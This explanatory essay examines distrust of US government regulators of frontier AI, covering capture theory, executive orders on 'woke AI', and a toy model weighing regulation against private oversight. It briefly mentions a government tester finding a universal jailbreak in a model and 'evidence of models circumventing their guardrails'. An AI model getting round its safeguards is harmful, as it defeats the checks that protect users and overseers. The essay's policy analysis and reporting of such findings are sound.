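# Distrust of government regulators of frontier AI, and the case for private oversight

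## What is the dispute about, and which officials does each side fear?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Four American companies lead in building them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. In September 2026, after a series of hacking incidents, all four endorsed a possible pause in development. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) found wide agreement that the industry needs oversight, but little trust in the companies or in the safety advocates who come from inside them.

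Government is the obvious choice to oversee frontier AI companies, but many people who want oversight worry that the officials who write and enforce the rules will have other aims. Some conclude that private bodies should do the work instead. Private oversight here means that a non-government body sets standards for AI developers, or tests, audits or monitors them. One such body is the third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices.

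### The jobs inside "regulation"

Regulation covers several jobs that need not belong to the same body. In American car safety, one agency does most of them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), comparing car safety with AI, notes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs the crash tests, analyses the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. For frontier models, these jobs are spread across different bodies, and nobody is responsible for some of them.

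Writing a standard means stating in advance what a developer must do, for example which dangerous capabilities should stop a launch. The large developers now write their own. California requires the largest to publish theirs and to report serious incidents within 15 days, according to the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026). Testing means running experiments on the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (a way past the model's safeguards on almost any subject) and published the result. Auditing means checking whether a company's staff did what the standard requires. Gadinis thinks this is what's missing, since nobody independent confirms that a company followed its own process. Licensing gives somebody the power to hold back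 a release, and punishment follows a breach of the rules.

An official with the wrong aims can do more damage in some of these jobs than in others. Developers can ignore a bad voluntary standard unless someone makes it compulsory. A tester can suppress a finding. A licensor can delay a product worth billions until the company does something unrelated to safety, which is why so much of the argument concerns who could block a release.

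The federal body that comes closest to a frontier AI regulator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.) The center was called the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it its present name in the second half of 2026. It tests models but does not license them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping to develop voluntary standards, and evaluating "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks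 and biological or chemical weapons. None of the listed duties gives it the power to stop a release or fine anyone. CAISSI is also supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so it defends the industry's interests abroad while also testing its models for danger.

CAISI does have access to developers' models. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see the models' underlying capabilities. But the center receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and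 fired them within days. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reported that the next director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months, with no public reason given. The head of NIST has filled in since.

### Incompetent, captured or hostile

People who distrust regulators often conflate three complaints. The first is incompetence, meaning that the agency lacks the experts and money, or the understanding of the technology, to do its job. The second is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The third, which is at issue here, is that officials have hostile priorities, meaning aims that conflict with what the rule's supporters wanted it to do.

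Hostility in this sense always depends on that person's purpose. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of the center's name in 2025, he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Someone who had wanted the institute to look for catastrophic risks would consider that a hostile priority, but someone who believed the institute was being used to police speech would think the change had rescued it.

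The right remedy depends on which complaint is right. More money and better scientists help an agency that is failing at a job its leaders want done, but if the leaders want something else, the same resources will help them pursue that more effectively. The remedy for capture is distance between regulator and industry, such as limits on moving between the two. That does little about an official who never took a company's money and sincerely believes in a different goal.

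A single event can fit all three diagnoses. During 2026 the center stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems were performing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that CAISSI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center may have stopped publishing the reports because it had lost directors and had a small budget, because it was deferring to the technology industry, as some critics suspect, or because the White House wanted to control alarming findings. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the center. Some observers argued that the new arrangement's closeness to Trump could bring the division more prominence and perhaps more funding. The center was still releasing some work on 24 November, when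 it asked for public comment on a draft document, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

### Who fears whom

Safety advocates fear officials who put speed and rivalry with China first. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a May 2026 column whose author discloses a fiancé at Anthropic, collected some of the many statements by officials that support this fear. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, described a "doomer industrial complex." Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear." The administration's own website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, opens by announcing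 that America is in a race and intends to win it.

The administration's actions matched its rhetoric. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI testing on the first day of his second term, and in spring 2026 administration officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills with safety and transparency requirements. Safety advocates can find this alarming without assuming bad faith. Vance argued that heavy rules might kill a young industry and that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. Someone who believes that will use a safety agency sparingly, however well it is run.

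Accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, instead fear officials who are guided by the AI safety movement, as do a number of founders and investors. Much of that movement's money and many of its people come from effective altruism, a philanthropic school whose followers try to calculate how to do the most good and which has made AI catastrophe one of its main causes. Sacks called the safety campaign a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering." Olson reported that Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both pointed out that a slowdown brokered by the leading companies could preserve those companies' lead. The investor Gavin Baker said, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence." Critics also distrust the evaluators, some of which employ former staff of the companies or accept free use of their models, and have singled out METR's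 ties to the industry.

This camp also fears that officials will use AI regulation to pursue equity goals. The policy writer Dean Ball made this complaint just after the 2024 election in Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*. Ball criticized "everything is everything" liberalism, the habit of using each government action to advance nearly every priority an administration has. Ball's example was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide. One passage recommends that, before releasing a system, developers consult trade associations, advocacy groups, environmental groups, affected communities and others about trade-offs involving equity, the planet and the economy. Ball accepted this as optional advice but objected that it was becoming law, because state bills and laws had begun to cite the framework, some as a minimum standard for compliance. Ball also thought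 so diffuse an approach would fail to reduce the serious risks, but the main complaint was that officials were pursuing social aims through a document that many people wanted for technical safety.

Civil libertarians fear a state that controls speech or watches its citizens through AI. The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) accused the administration of making companies "fall in line with the administration's version of reality." Licensing would give officials more opportunity to do this. In May 2026, when the White House was considering government review of new models, Platformer reported critics' concern that officials would block the release of models with "woke" output, or use the threat to extract other favours. The record on surveillance is mixed. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum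 of June 2026 prohibits using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" against US citizens. A civil libertarian would find the word "unauthorized" weak, because the government decides which surveillance to authorise.

Progressives fear officials who are too close to the companies. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for denying that AI needs regulation, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The magazine labelled the piece "Regulatory capture", a phrase Sacks also uses. Sacks and Noah both suspect these companies of wanting to shape the rules for themselves. Sacks concludes that government should hold back, while Noah wants it to act without letting the companies design the result. The progressive complaint is mostly about capture, but it becomes one about hostile priorities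 when an official shares the industry's goals out of conviction rather than because of lobbying.

### The order against "woke AI"

The clearest example of a government writing its own values into AI requirements is Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) developed according to two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may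 not deliberately encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The dispute is over who decides what truth and neutrality require, since few people object to either, and the order's preamble already makes some of those decisions. Trump gave the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, which is a factual error by almost anyone's standard. But the preamble also defines DEI to include any "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. These ideas are contested and have their own research literatures, so treating their presence in a model as a distortion means taking a side. Trump was blunter in public. Axios's *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as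 saying that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their AI models.

The order reversed the approach of the Biden-era framework that Ball attacked, though both administrations said they were removing bias. NIST had told developers to manage "systemic" bias, including bias in organisational norms and in the wider society, and "human-cognitive" bias, which can operate without discriminatory intent. Two and a half years later, a developer who had built that advice into a product faced a president who listed "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the marks of a corrupted model.

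The order works through money. It applies only to what the government buys, and its text advises hesitation about regulating how models function in the private market. Agencies must put the two principles into their contracts, and a vendor that fails to correct a breach within a reasonable period can lose the contract and pay the cost of taking the system out of service. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed instructions in December 2025. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to request four things from every vendor:

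- the acceptable use policy
- summary documents on the model, its training data or the wider system
- guides for users
- a channel for reporting answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask about the model's training, its standing instructions, content filters, bias test results, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires two years after its date unless the budget director decides otherwise. Vought also restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI".

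Lawyers and civil libertarians read these documents differently. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* calls the guidance "relatively limited", since it bars no particular model and mainly demands disclosure. The Brennan Center, writing in August 2025, a week after the order and months before the memo, granted that the text leaves vendors some latitude but saw the danger in how officials might use it. If an answer that offends the administration goes viral, officials could threaten the developer's federal contracts until it retrains the model. Because companies build public products on the same models, a student's chatbot would change along with the government's. The two readings are compatible, since the written requirements are mild but officials have wide discretion in applying them. The Brennan Center thought it too early to say how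 companies would respond, so its account of degraded models was a forecast.

The principles have spread since then. In August 2026 Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to parts of a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). By 1 October the agency had issued a version that contracting officers could use immediately, before any formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Three weeks later the Pentagon sent its acquisition leaders guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought's memo had exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable.

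None of this involved a regulator with power over the private market, which is why people on several sides find the case instructive. If an administration can make a contested idea of neutrality a condition of federal purchases, a later administration of either party could make its own idea a condition of a licence. That condition would be harder to refuse, because a company that can give up federal customers still needs permission to release its product.

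### How stable are officials' views?

Fear of today's officials is a weaker guide to designing institutions if those officials change their minds or their successors differ. Ball argued in his essay, at a time when most safety advocates saw Trump's victory as a disaster, that Trump and the Republicans were "far better positioned to take major AI risks seriously" than the Democrats, because they would not tie the subject to a progressive cultural agenda. He thought they could hire good technical people, leave them to work, and build partnerships with the frontier companies. He described this as an opportunity rather than a prediction, and said that seizing it would take effort, statesmanship and probably compromise.

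The opportunity went unused for about fifteen months. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the government considered it a national security risk. By early May officials were discussing formal review of new models before release, an idea close to the Biden policy they had mocked. The testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came the same week. On 2 June Trump signed an order that tasks the National Security Agency with deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and setting up a way for developers to submit them voluntarily before release. "The political winds have shifted in our direction on this," Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action had said as early as February.

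Klare traced the change to more than one cause. Officials had reason to worry about the technology after Mythos and evidence of models circumventing their guardrails, and about the companies after the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over limits on military use. The June memorandum therefore contains testing requirements that safety advocates would welcome, but it also lets the government end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act in ways "inconsistent with" administration policy, which is close to what civil libertarians had feared.

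In September the administration's public position shifted back towards opposing regulation. After the heads of the leading companies called for a slowdown, Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, counted this as the third time in three days that Trump had pushed back against calls for safety regulation. The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) quoted more of the post, including a reference to a "SICK conspiracy" and the claim that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" That claim is hard to reconcile with a hands-off philosophy, and suggests that Trump sees little need for new rules but wants wide personal discretion. Two weeks later the White House produced an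 executive order and a voluntary accord with the industry, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but by November the administration had not explained how it would monitor the result.

Ball was partly right. The spring policy resembled the narrow, security-minded approach the essay described, with tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and nothing about equity. The partnerships also appeared, but the technical office was not well staffed. It had $10 million a year and no permanent director. The shift is hard to credit to the Republican Party, because it came more from a frightening model than from Republican philosophy. No one can know how a Democratic administration would have handled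 Mythos, though Biden's order had already told companies to test new models and share the results before release.

The administration's position also shifted less than the rhetoric implied. From Paris in February 2025 to the White House accord nineteen months later, it wanted to beat China and preferred voluntary arrangements to binding ones. As its estimate of the danger changed, so did the amount of testing it would tolerate. This offers safety advocates some comfort, since evidence evidently can move hostile officials, but it is risky to build institutions that depend on such shifts. If an advocate had designed a licensing agency around the officials of May 2026, by mid-September that agency would have answered to a president who thought the presidency was a sufficient guardrail.

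Gadinis concluded from that post that independent private bodies should write the standards and do the auditing. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury wanted an industry-run regulator answerable to a Treasury official. In Gadinis's view, each proposal ends with a federal official whom the president can fire at will, which is why the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX "want rules and fear the regulator." Whether his solution is sound depends on whether the state is reliable enough to oversee frontier AI, given how its officials' aims differ and shift, and whether private oversight can replace the state or only take over some of its jobs.

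## Why might a regulator pursue aims its supporters did not intend?

A president can deliberately turn a regulator against its original purpose, but agencies also drift from their founders' aims without anyone planning it. Economists and political scientists have studied why since the early 1970s, mostly in the public choice tradition, which assumes that voters, legislators and officials respond to incentives much as buyers and sellers do. People who distrust AI regulation have borrowed heavily from this work but often leave out its qualifications.

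### Rules that serve the industry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler started from the state's power to coerce, a resource that even its most powerful citizens lack. Industries can profit from that power, so he expected them to seek it. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Readers now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although the phrase does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

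Stigler expected any industry with enough political influence to use it to keep out new rivals. A cash subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, whereas a licence requirement keeps them away. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. Would-be interstate truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew greatly. The equivalent in AI would be a required licence to train or release a large model. A company that already employs lawyers and testing teams could get one more easily than a start-up.

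The public seldom stops such arrangements because each person loses little. Stigler put the cost of American oil import quotas at $5 billion or more a year, spread over every buyer of petroleum products. Voters choose representatives rarely and on many issues at once, so few have reason to study a quota, while the industry has a strong reason to study it and will fund the opponent of a politician who refuses to help. Stigler guessed that a more concentrated industry could put more resources into its campaign, and few industries are as concentrated as frontier AI.

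He also thought it useless to lecture the regulators. He compared criticising a commission for favouring the industry it regulates to criticising a grocery chain for selling groceries. In his view, only a change in the commission's political support would change its behaviour. If he was right, safety advocates who get sympathetic people appointed to an AI agency gain only temporary influence.

Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. A ProMarket retrospective, published fifty years later, lists overclaiming first among five weaknesses in the article. Stigler acknowledged that more than half the coefficients were statistically insignificant in his analysis of when states began licensing various occupations. His trucking data supported him better. In the early 1930s, states set looser weight limits for trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railways ran long hauls, on which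 trucks competed less with rail. Regulation does not always favour the largest firms. The smallest refineries received oil quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%. Small firms have votes and sympathetic legislators, and a law on AI could favour them too.

*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes a milder version from the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that make people safer can still hurt competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can, and many smaller banks left the market after the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. This version is more useful for frontier AI because a testing requirement could both reduce the danger and protect the leading companies.

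AI policy specialists have mostly feared the opposite, that the industry will escape regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interviews conducted in early 2024 with experts from government, universities and advocacy groups. It excluded anyone then employed by a company that develops general-purpose models. Most of the experts worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, though most did not think US policy was already captured. They agreed much less about what regulation is for. They named 14 goals that would serve the public interest. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the interviews, but the next most common goal came up in only seven. With supporters this divided, any AI regulator will pursue aims that some of them did not intend.

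Stigler's theory explains why some officials serve the companies they regulate. He mentioned that the state might single out an industry "to be used for alien purposes", which the heads of several AI companies now fear, but nearly all of his article is about industries that benefit from regulation.

### Agencies designed by friends and enemies

The political scientist Terry Moe argued that an agency can pursue aims its supporters did not intend because of the bargain that creates it. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his 1989 chapter *The politics of bureaucratic structure*, quotes him as writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

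The groups that win a new agency know that their opponents may govern later. To protect the agency, they write rigid rules into the law, staff it with professionals who resist interference, keep political appointees few and let the courts review its decisions. Moe pointed out that they would never choose these arrangements on technical grounds alone. The same protections mean that friendly politicians cannot easily fix the agency either.

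The losing side usually has enough votes to demand concessions. It asks for chances to appeal and delay, for "objective" assessments of each decision's consequences, and for appointments that let politicians influence the agency. Moe described these opponents as "dedicated to crippling the bureaucracy." Presidents, who want control of the whole executive branch, then add their own layer of supervision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, was shaped this way. Unions feared that later governments would leave the agency inactive, so they gave it awkward mechanisms to force it to act, while businesses used the compromise to split its authority among several bodies.

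A frontier AI agency could easily begin the same way. Safety advocates would ask for fixed danger thresholds and scientists with secure jobs. Accelerationists would ask for quick appeals and a director the president can dismiss. One statute could grant all of these requests. The resulting agency would be slow to adapt to new dangers, but a new president could quickly take control of it by replacing the director.

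*Power and Political Institutions* (Moe, 2005) adds that an agency can outlive the coalition that created it. American lawmaking gives opponents many chances to block a bill, so protecting an existing agency takes far fewer allies than creating one, and its defenders need not be its founders. People who opposed the agency's creation are still subject to it, because they cannot walk away as a firm can from a contract it dislikes. If an election then puts those opponents in power, the founders may be subject to an agency that they lack the votes to abolish.

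But governments often terminate or restructure agencies, as Gersen (2011) observes in *Designing Agencies*, a survey of this literature. The federal AI testing centre, for example, has had three names under two presidents. Safety advocates therefore have reason to fear both that a useful agency will disappear and that a harmful one will survive.

### Procedures written against future officials

If an agency departs from what legislators intended, they could in principle pass a new law to correct it. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explained why this tends to fail. Their diagrams use two dimensions, but a single scale from lax to strict is enough to show the logic. Suppose the House of Representatives wants a policy of 2, the Senate wants 5 and the president wants 8, and they agree on 5. The agency then enforces 7. The House and Senate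 object, but the president prefers 7 to 5 and vetoes any bill to restore the deal. If the agency instead enforces 12, all three want a correction, but they now bargain from 12 and could settle anywhere from 4 to 8, so they may not return to 5.

The main historical case McCubbins and colleagues use is the Clean Air Act. In the 1970s the courts held that the 1970 law required the government to prevent "significant deterioration" of air quality. McCubbins and colleagues argue that this was an unplanned change of policy. The three sides disagreed too much to undo it, so in 1977 Congress instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep a fuller written record of its rulemaking and give clearer reasons for each decision.

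The president has an advantage over Congress in steering a regulator and can change policy by firing agency heads and issuing executive orders, without the consent of either chamber. Shifts towards the president's wishes are therefore the hardest for Congress to reverse.

McCubbins and colleagues concluded that legislators do better to constrain an agency before it acts. Under the most formal procedure, officials must announce that they are considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with cross-examined witnesses and set out the evidence for their choice. These steps delay the change and warn the law's original supporters while the old policy still stands. The law can also "stack the deck" for the groups it is meant to help through the burden of proof. A drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it, whereas a chemical can be sold unless someone proves that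 it is dangerous. Budgets matter too, because an agency that can afford to gather its own information depends less on well-organised interests. A small budget like CAISI's therefore shifts influence towards developers, even if no official sympathises with them.

These techniques can also bring unrelated aims into a safety agency. Legislators may know which groups they want heard even if they don't know what policy they will want in ten years. If unions, copyright holders and defence contractors help to pass an AI bill, each can ask for a guaranteed role in the agency's decisions. The consultation list that Ball attacked was only in a voluntary guide, but legislators drafting a statute would have stronger reasons to include such a list because they need votes. McCubbins and colleagues also expected a well-designed agency to run on "autopilot", changing its policies as its favoured groups change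 their minds. They counted this as a merit because Congress need not pass a new law each time. But someone who backed the bill only to prevent catastrophes might find, a few years later, that the groups with a guaranteed role care about something else.

Tests of the theory have had mixed results. Balla, in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1998), examined how officials responded to public comments when the government restructured the way Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans, pays doctors. The theory predicts that comment procedures would lead officials to favour the doctors the reform was supposed to benefit, but they responded more to the doctors who expected their fees to fall. Gersen accepts that procedures affect what agencies do but doubts that they work as the theory predicts. Gersen also distinguishes between officials who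 depart from a law and later politicians who undo it. A procedure that helps today's legislators control an agency will help their successors just as much. Procedures can also delay rules for too long. A two-year rulemaking may protect a bargain over air pollution, but frontier models change so quickly that a rule governing them could be obsolete on the day it takes effect.

### The same arguments applied to AI

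Maxwell Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024) addressed people who worry about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. He conceded that private developers have bad incentives and may be moving too fast, but denied that this alone justifies government involvement. He argued that supporters of regulation must also show that governments would improve those incentives, and he thought governments' own incentives were worse.

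He argued that most of the harm from an extinction would fall outside any one country's borders and after the next election, so governments will neglect the risk as they have neglected public debt and climate change. Military competition also pushes them to develop AI faster. He cited nuclear technology, which governments regulated strictly while still racing to build the most dangerous weapons in history. Civilian nuclear power, meanwhile, stagnated. He expected controls on AI to slow the whole field, but to slow weapons, propaganda and predictive policing less than other uses.

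Tabarrok's second argument was that even a very successful campaign can backfire. The environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. By his account, the law now has exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms, and its paperwork hurts a clean-energy start-up more than it hurts Shell. Many AI proposals would have governments permit models the way this law permits construction. He saw concern about AI safety starting to be diverted in a similar way in the Senate in May 2023, when Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted OpenAI's Sam Altman as calling superhuman AI perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.

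The two historical cases show that this can happen, but not how often. Tabarrok chose an environmental law that went wrong and did not count the ones that worked. The nuclear case lacks a comparison, since nobody knows what private companies would have done with unregulated bomb materials. The politics has also partly changed since April 2024, when he could write that no government would consider regulating misalignment, the danger that an AI system acts on its own aims against human interests. By autumn 2026 American senators were proposing a pause and an office able to block releases. The administration's turn towards testing after Claude Mythos still fits his account, because a model that can break into American computers threatens the country's own systems while those officials are in office. It is weaker evidence of how they would treat a slow, global danger.

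The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn made a similar case through fiction in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. Its four short stories are archetypes, and some were written to contradict each other. Still, 1a3orn strongly expected more than one of the patterns to appear if heavy regulation passed.

The first story is about wasted safety work. Congress has created an AI safety agency and written its rules before a major technical advance. A company needs the agency's approval to launch a model that has passed the standard safety checks. But the model breaches the equity rules because it is slightly worse than its predecessor at recognising people with facial tattoos, heavy piercings or partly shaved heads. Alice, a safety researcher, suspects that the model has dangerous abilities nobody has found. Her manager has given her two months to look for them, with a colleague's help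 for a month, and they have found nothing. He now orders her to work only on the face recognition or lose her job, because the law requires that fix but not her search.

This could happen in reality only if a company has a fixed number of safety staff, the approval is compulsory, and the law changes more slowly than the research. All three conditions are plausible. But a rule that diverts safety work does harm only if the company would otherwise have done that work, and the story doesn't establish that it would have. The manager's boss had lost patience with her search after three weeks, so even without the agency the company might have launched the model and moved Alice to something profitable.

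The second story shows how an agency comes to favour well-connected firms without anyone bribing it. The agency rations computing power. A small group applies to run a harmless experiment in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and officials reject the request again without explanation. They approve huge requests from the leading AI companies and defence contractors, which have dealt with the government for years. Officials regard these organisations as national assets, and the application form was designed for their kind of request. One character explains that a coalition with incompatible goals created the agency, so it has no real goals, only procedures, "which we don't fit into particularly well." Moe and McCubbins and colleagues had described the same process in political science terms.

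In the other two stories, the rules are so strict that regulators can make things worse even by following the law exactly. In one, the United States bans most AI research out of fear, and the research moves to countries that care less about safety. In the other, a licence requirement for models above a certain size eliminates freely available ones, so everybody has to buy from three giant companies.

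### Would doing nothing be safer?

In one of the best-known replies to Tabarrok's post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, objected in the comments that advocates of regulation already knew how badly governments perform. He summarized their argument as "regulation often sucks or misfires, but we have to try", because leaving advanced AI unregulated would be even worse. He compared regulating AI to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

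The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that advocates of regulation had thought hard enough about how it could go wrong. When another commenter replied that nearly everyone in serious AI policy work had done so, Ngo answered that he meant papers, talks or at least blog posts, and had seen hardly any. He worried about rules strict enough to satisfy people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80%. Someone who puts it nearer 10% might reasonably think such rules could cause the catastrophe, by enabling totalitarian rule or by giving the most capable systems to governments that are worse than companies at alignment (making AI systems pursue the intended goals). Ngo thought this could be enough to stop the two groups from being natural allies. He called the possibility plausible but gave no probability.

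Kokotajlo shared more of this worry than his first reply suggested. He said he had told Ngo that capture was the most likely outcome, and he opposed "generic" calls for more AI regulation. His minimum proposal was to require developers to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build an extremely powerful one in secret, and to publish their reasons for believing that their safeguards work. His maximum was a single United Nations project with several countries voting on each major training run. He thought a general pause would be harder to capture than anything more complicated, though he did not expect one to happen. He thought the mix of testing and safeguards that governments then favoured was easy to corrupt, because it could end up restricting everyone except the largest companies. A reporting requirement gives officials little to withhold, so a hostile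 official has less to bargain with than an official who grants licences.

In response to Tabarrok's comparison, a commenter called cousin_it asked why anyone should trust companies that look only as far as the next quarter, if governments cannot handle existential risk because they look only as far as the next election. Tabarrok replied that companies do look further ahead, because the price of an asset reflects its future earnings. A farmer about to retire still protects the soil because ruined land would sell for less, but an official about to leave office lacks this incentive because he has no such asset to sell.

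A farm's sale price gives the farmer a reason to avoid damaging the farm, but little reason to avoid poisoning a neighbour's well, because the price doesn't reflect that harm. Most of the harm from a disastrous AI system would likewise fall on people who own no part of the company, and after an extinction no one would be left to buy the company. Tabarrok admitted that companies' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", so the question is still whether governments would make those incentives better or worse.

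Another commenter, quetzal_rainbow, asked how a lack of regulation would stop governments from working on AI. Tabarrok himself expected governments to pursue military AI whatever rules they imposed on companies, which makes the question harder to dismiss. If officials can already do much of the harm he feared, refusing to pass a new law prevents less of it than he supposed.

### How likely must hostile officials be?

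An example with invented numbers shows how these arguments trade off. Suppose the expected loss from frontier AI is 10 units with no oversight and 6 under a sound regulator. Under a hostile regulator it is 13, because officials use the law for other ends and get in the way of useful safety work. Private oversight, which has weaker powers, brings the loss to 8.5. If p is the probability that officials are hostile, the expected loss under regulation is

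6(1 − p) + 13p = 6 + 7p.

If p is the chance that hostile officials are in charge, regulation is better than no oversight when 6 + 7p is less than 10, or p is below 0.57. It is better than private oversight only when p is below 0.36. Someone who puts p at 0.45 should therefore prefer private oversight first, then regulation, then no oversight. Both sides of the argument under Tabarrok's post could accept these numbers, because Kokotajlo was mainly comparing regulation with no oversight.

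The calculation so far overstates the benefit of private oversight by assuming that it covers every developer. If some companies stay outside the scheme and those inside account for 60% of the risk, the scheme delivers only 60% of its 1.5-unit benefit, and the loss rises to 9.1. Regulation is then the better choice whenever p is below 0.44, and the person at 45% is close to indifferent.

It also assumes that hostile officials are harmless until Congress passes an AI law. Suppose they can add 2 units to the loss with powers they already have, for instance through government contracts. The loss under private oversight then becomes 9.1 + 2p. The loss under regulation stays at 6 + 7p, because the figure of 13 already covers everything a hostile government does. The threshold for p rises to 0.62.

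| Assumption | Loss under private oversight | Regulation does better if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Private oversight reaches every developer | 8.5 | 0.36 |
| It reaches 60% of the risk | 9.1 | 0.44 |
| It reaches 60%, and hostile officials can add 2 without a new law | 9.1 + 2p | 0.62 |

In general, regulation is the better choice when

p < (A − S) / (H − S − e),

where A is the loss under the alternative with well-meaning officials in power, S the loss under a sound regulator, H the loss under a hostile one, and e the harm that hostile officials can do without the new law. The formula holds as long as the denominator is positive. What counts against a proposed law is the harm it adds to powers officials already hold, so evidence that a government is hostile does not by itself settle the matter.

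Under the formula, Tabarrok would be right if a hostile regulator did enough harm. If it did 20 units of harm instead of 13, the last threshold in the table would fall from 0.62 to about 0.26. Ngo fears that strict rules might lead to totalitarian government, which in effect means that H is very large. Someone who shares this fear can oppose a powerful agency even while thinking hostile officials fairly unlikely.

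Moe's point about the survival of agencies affects p, which has to cover the whole life of the law. An agency might have sound leaders for its first four years and then an even chance of hostile ones for the next eight. Averaged over the twelve years, p would be one third, even if the founders trusted everyone they appointed. If the most dangerous models arrive late in that period, the later years deserve more weight and the effective p is higher.

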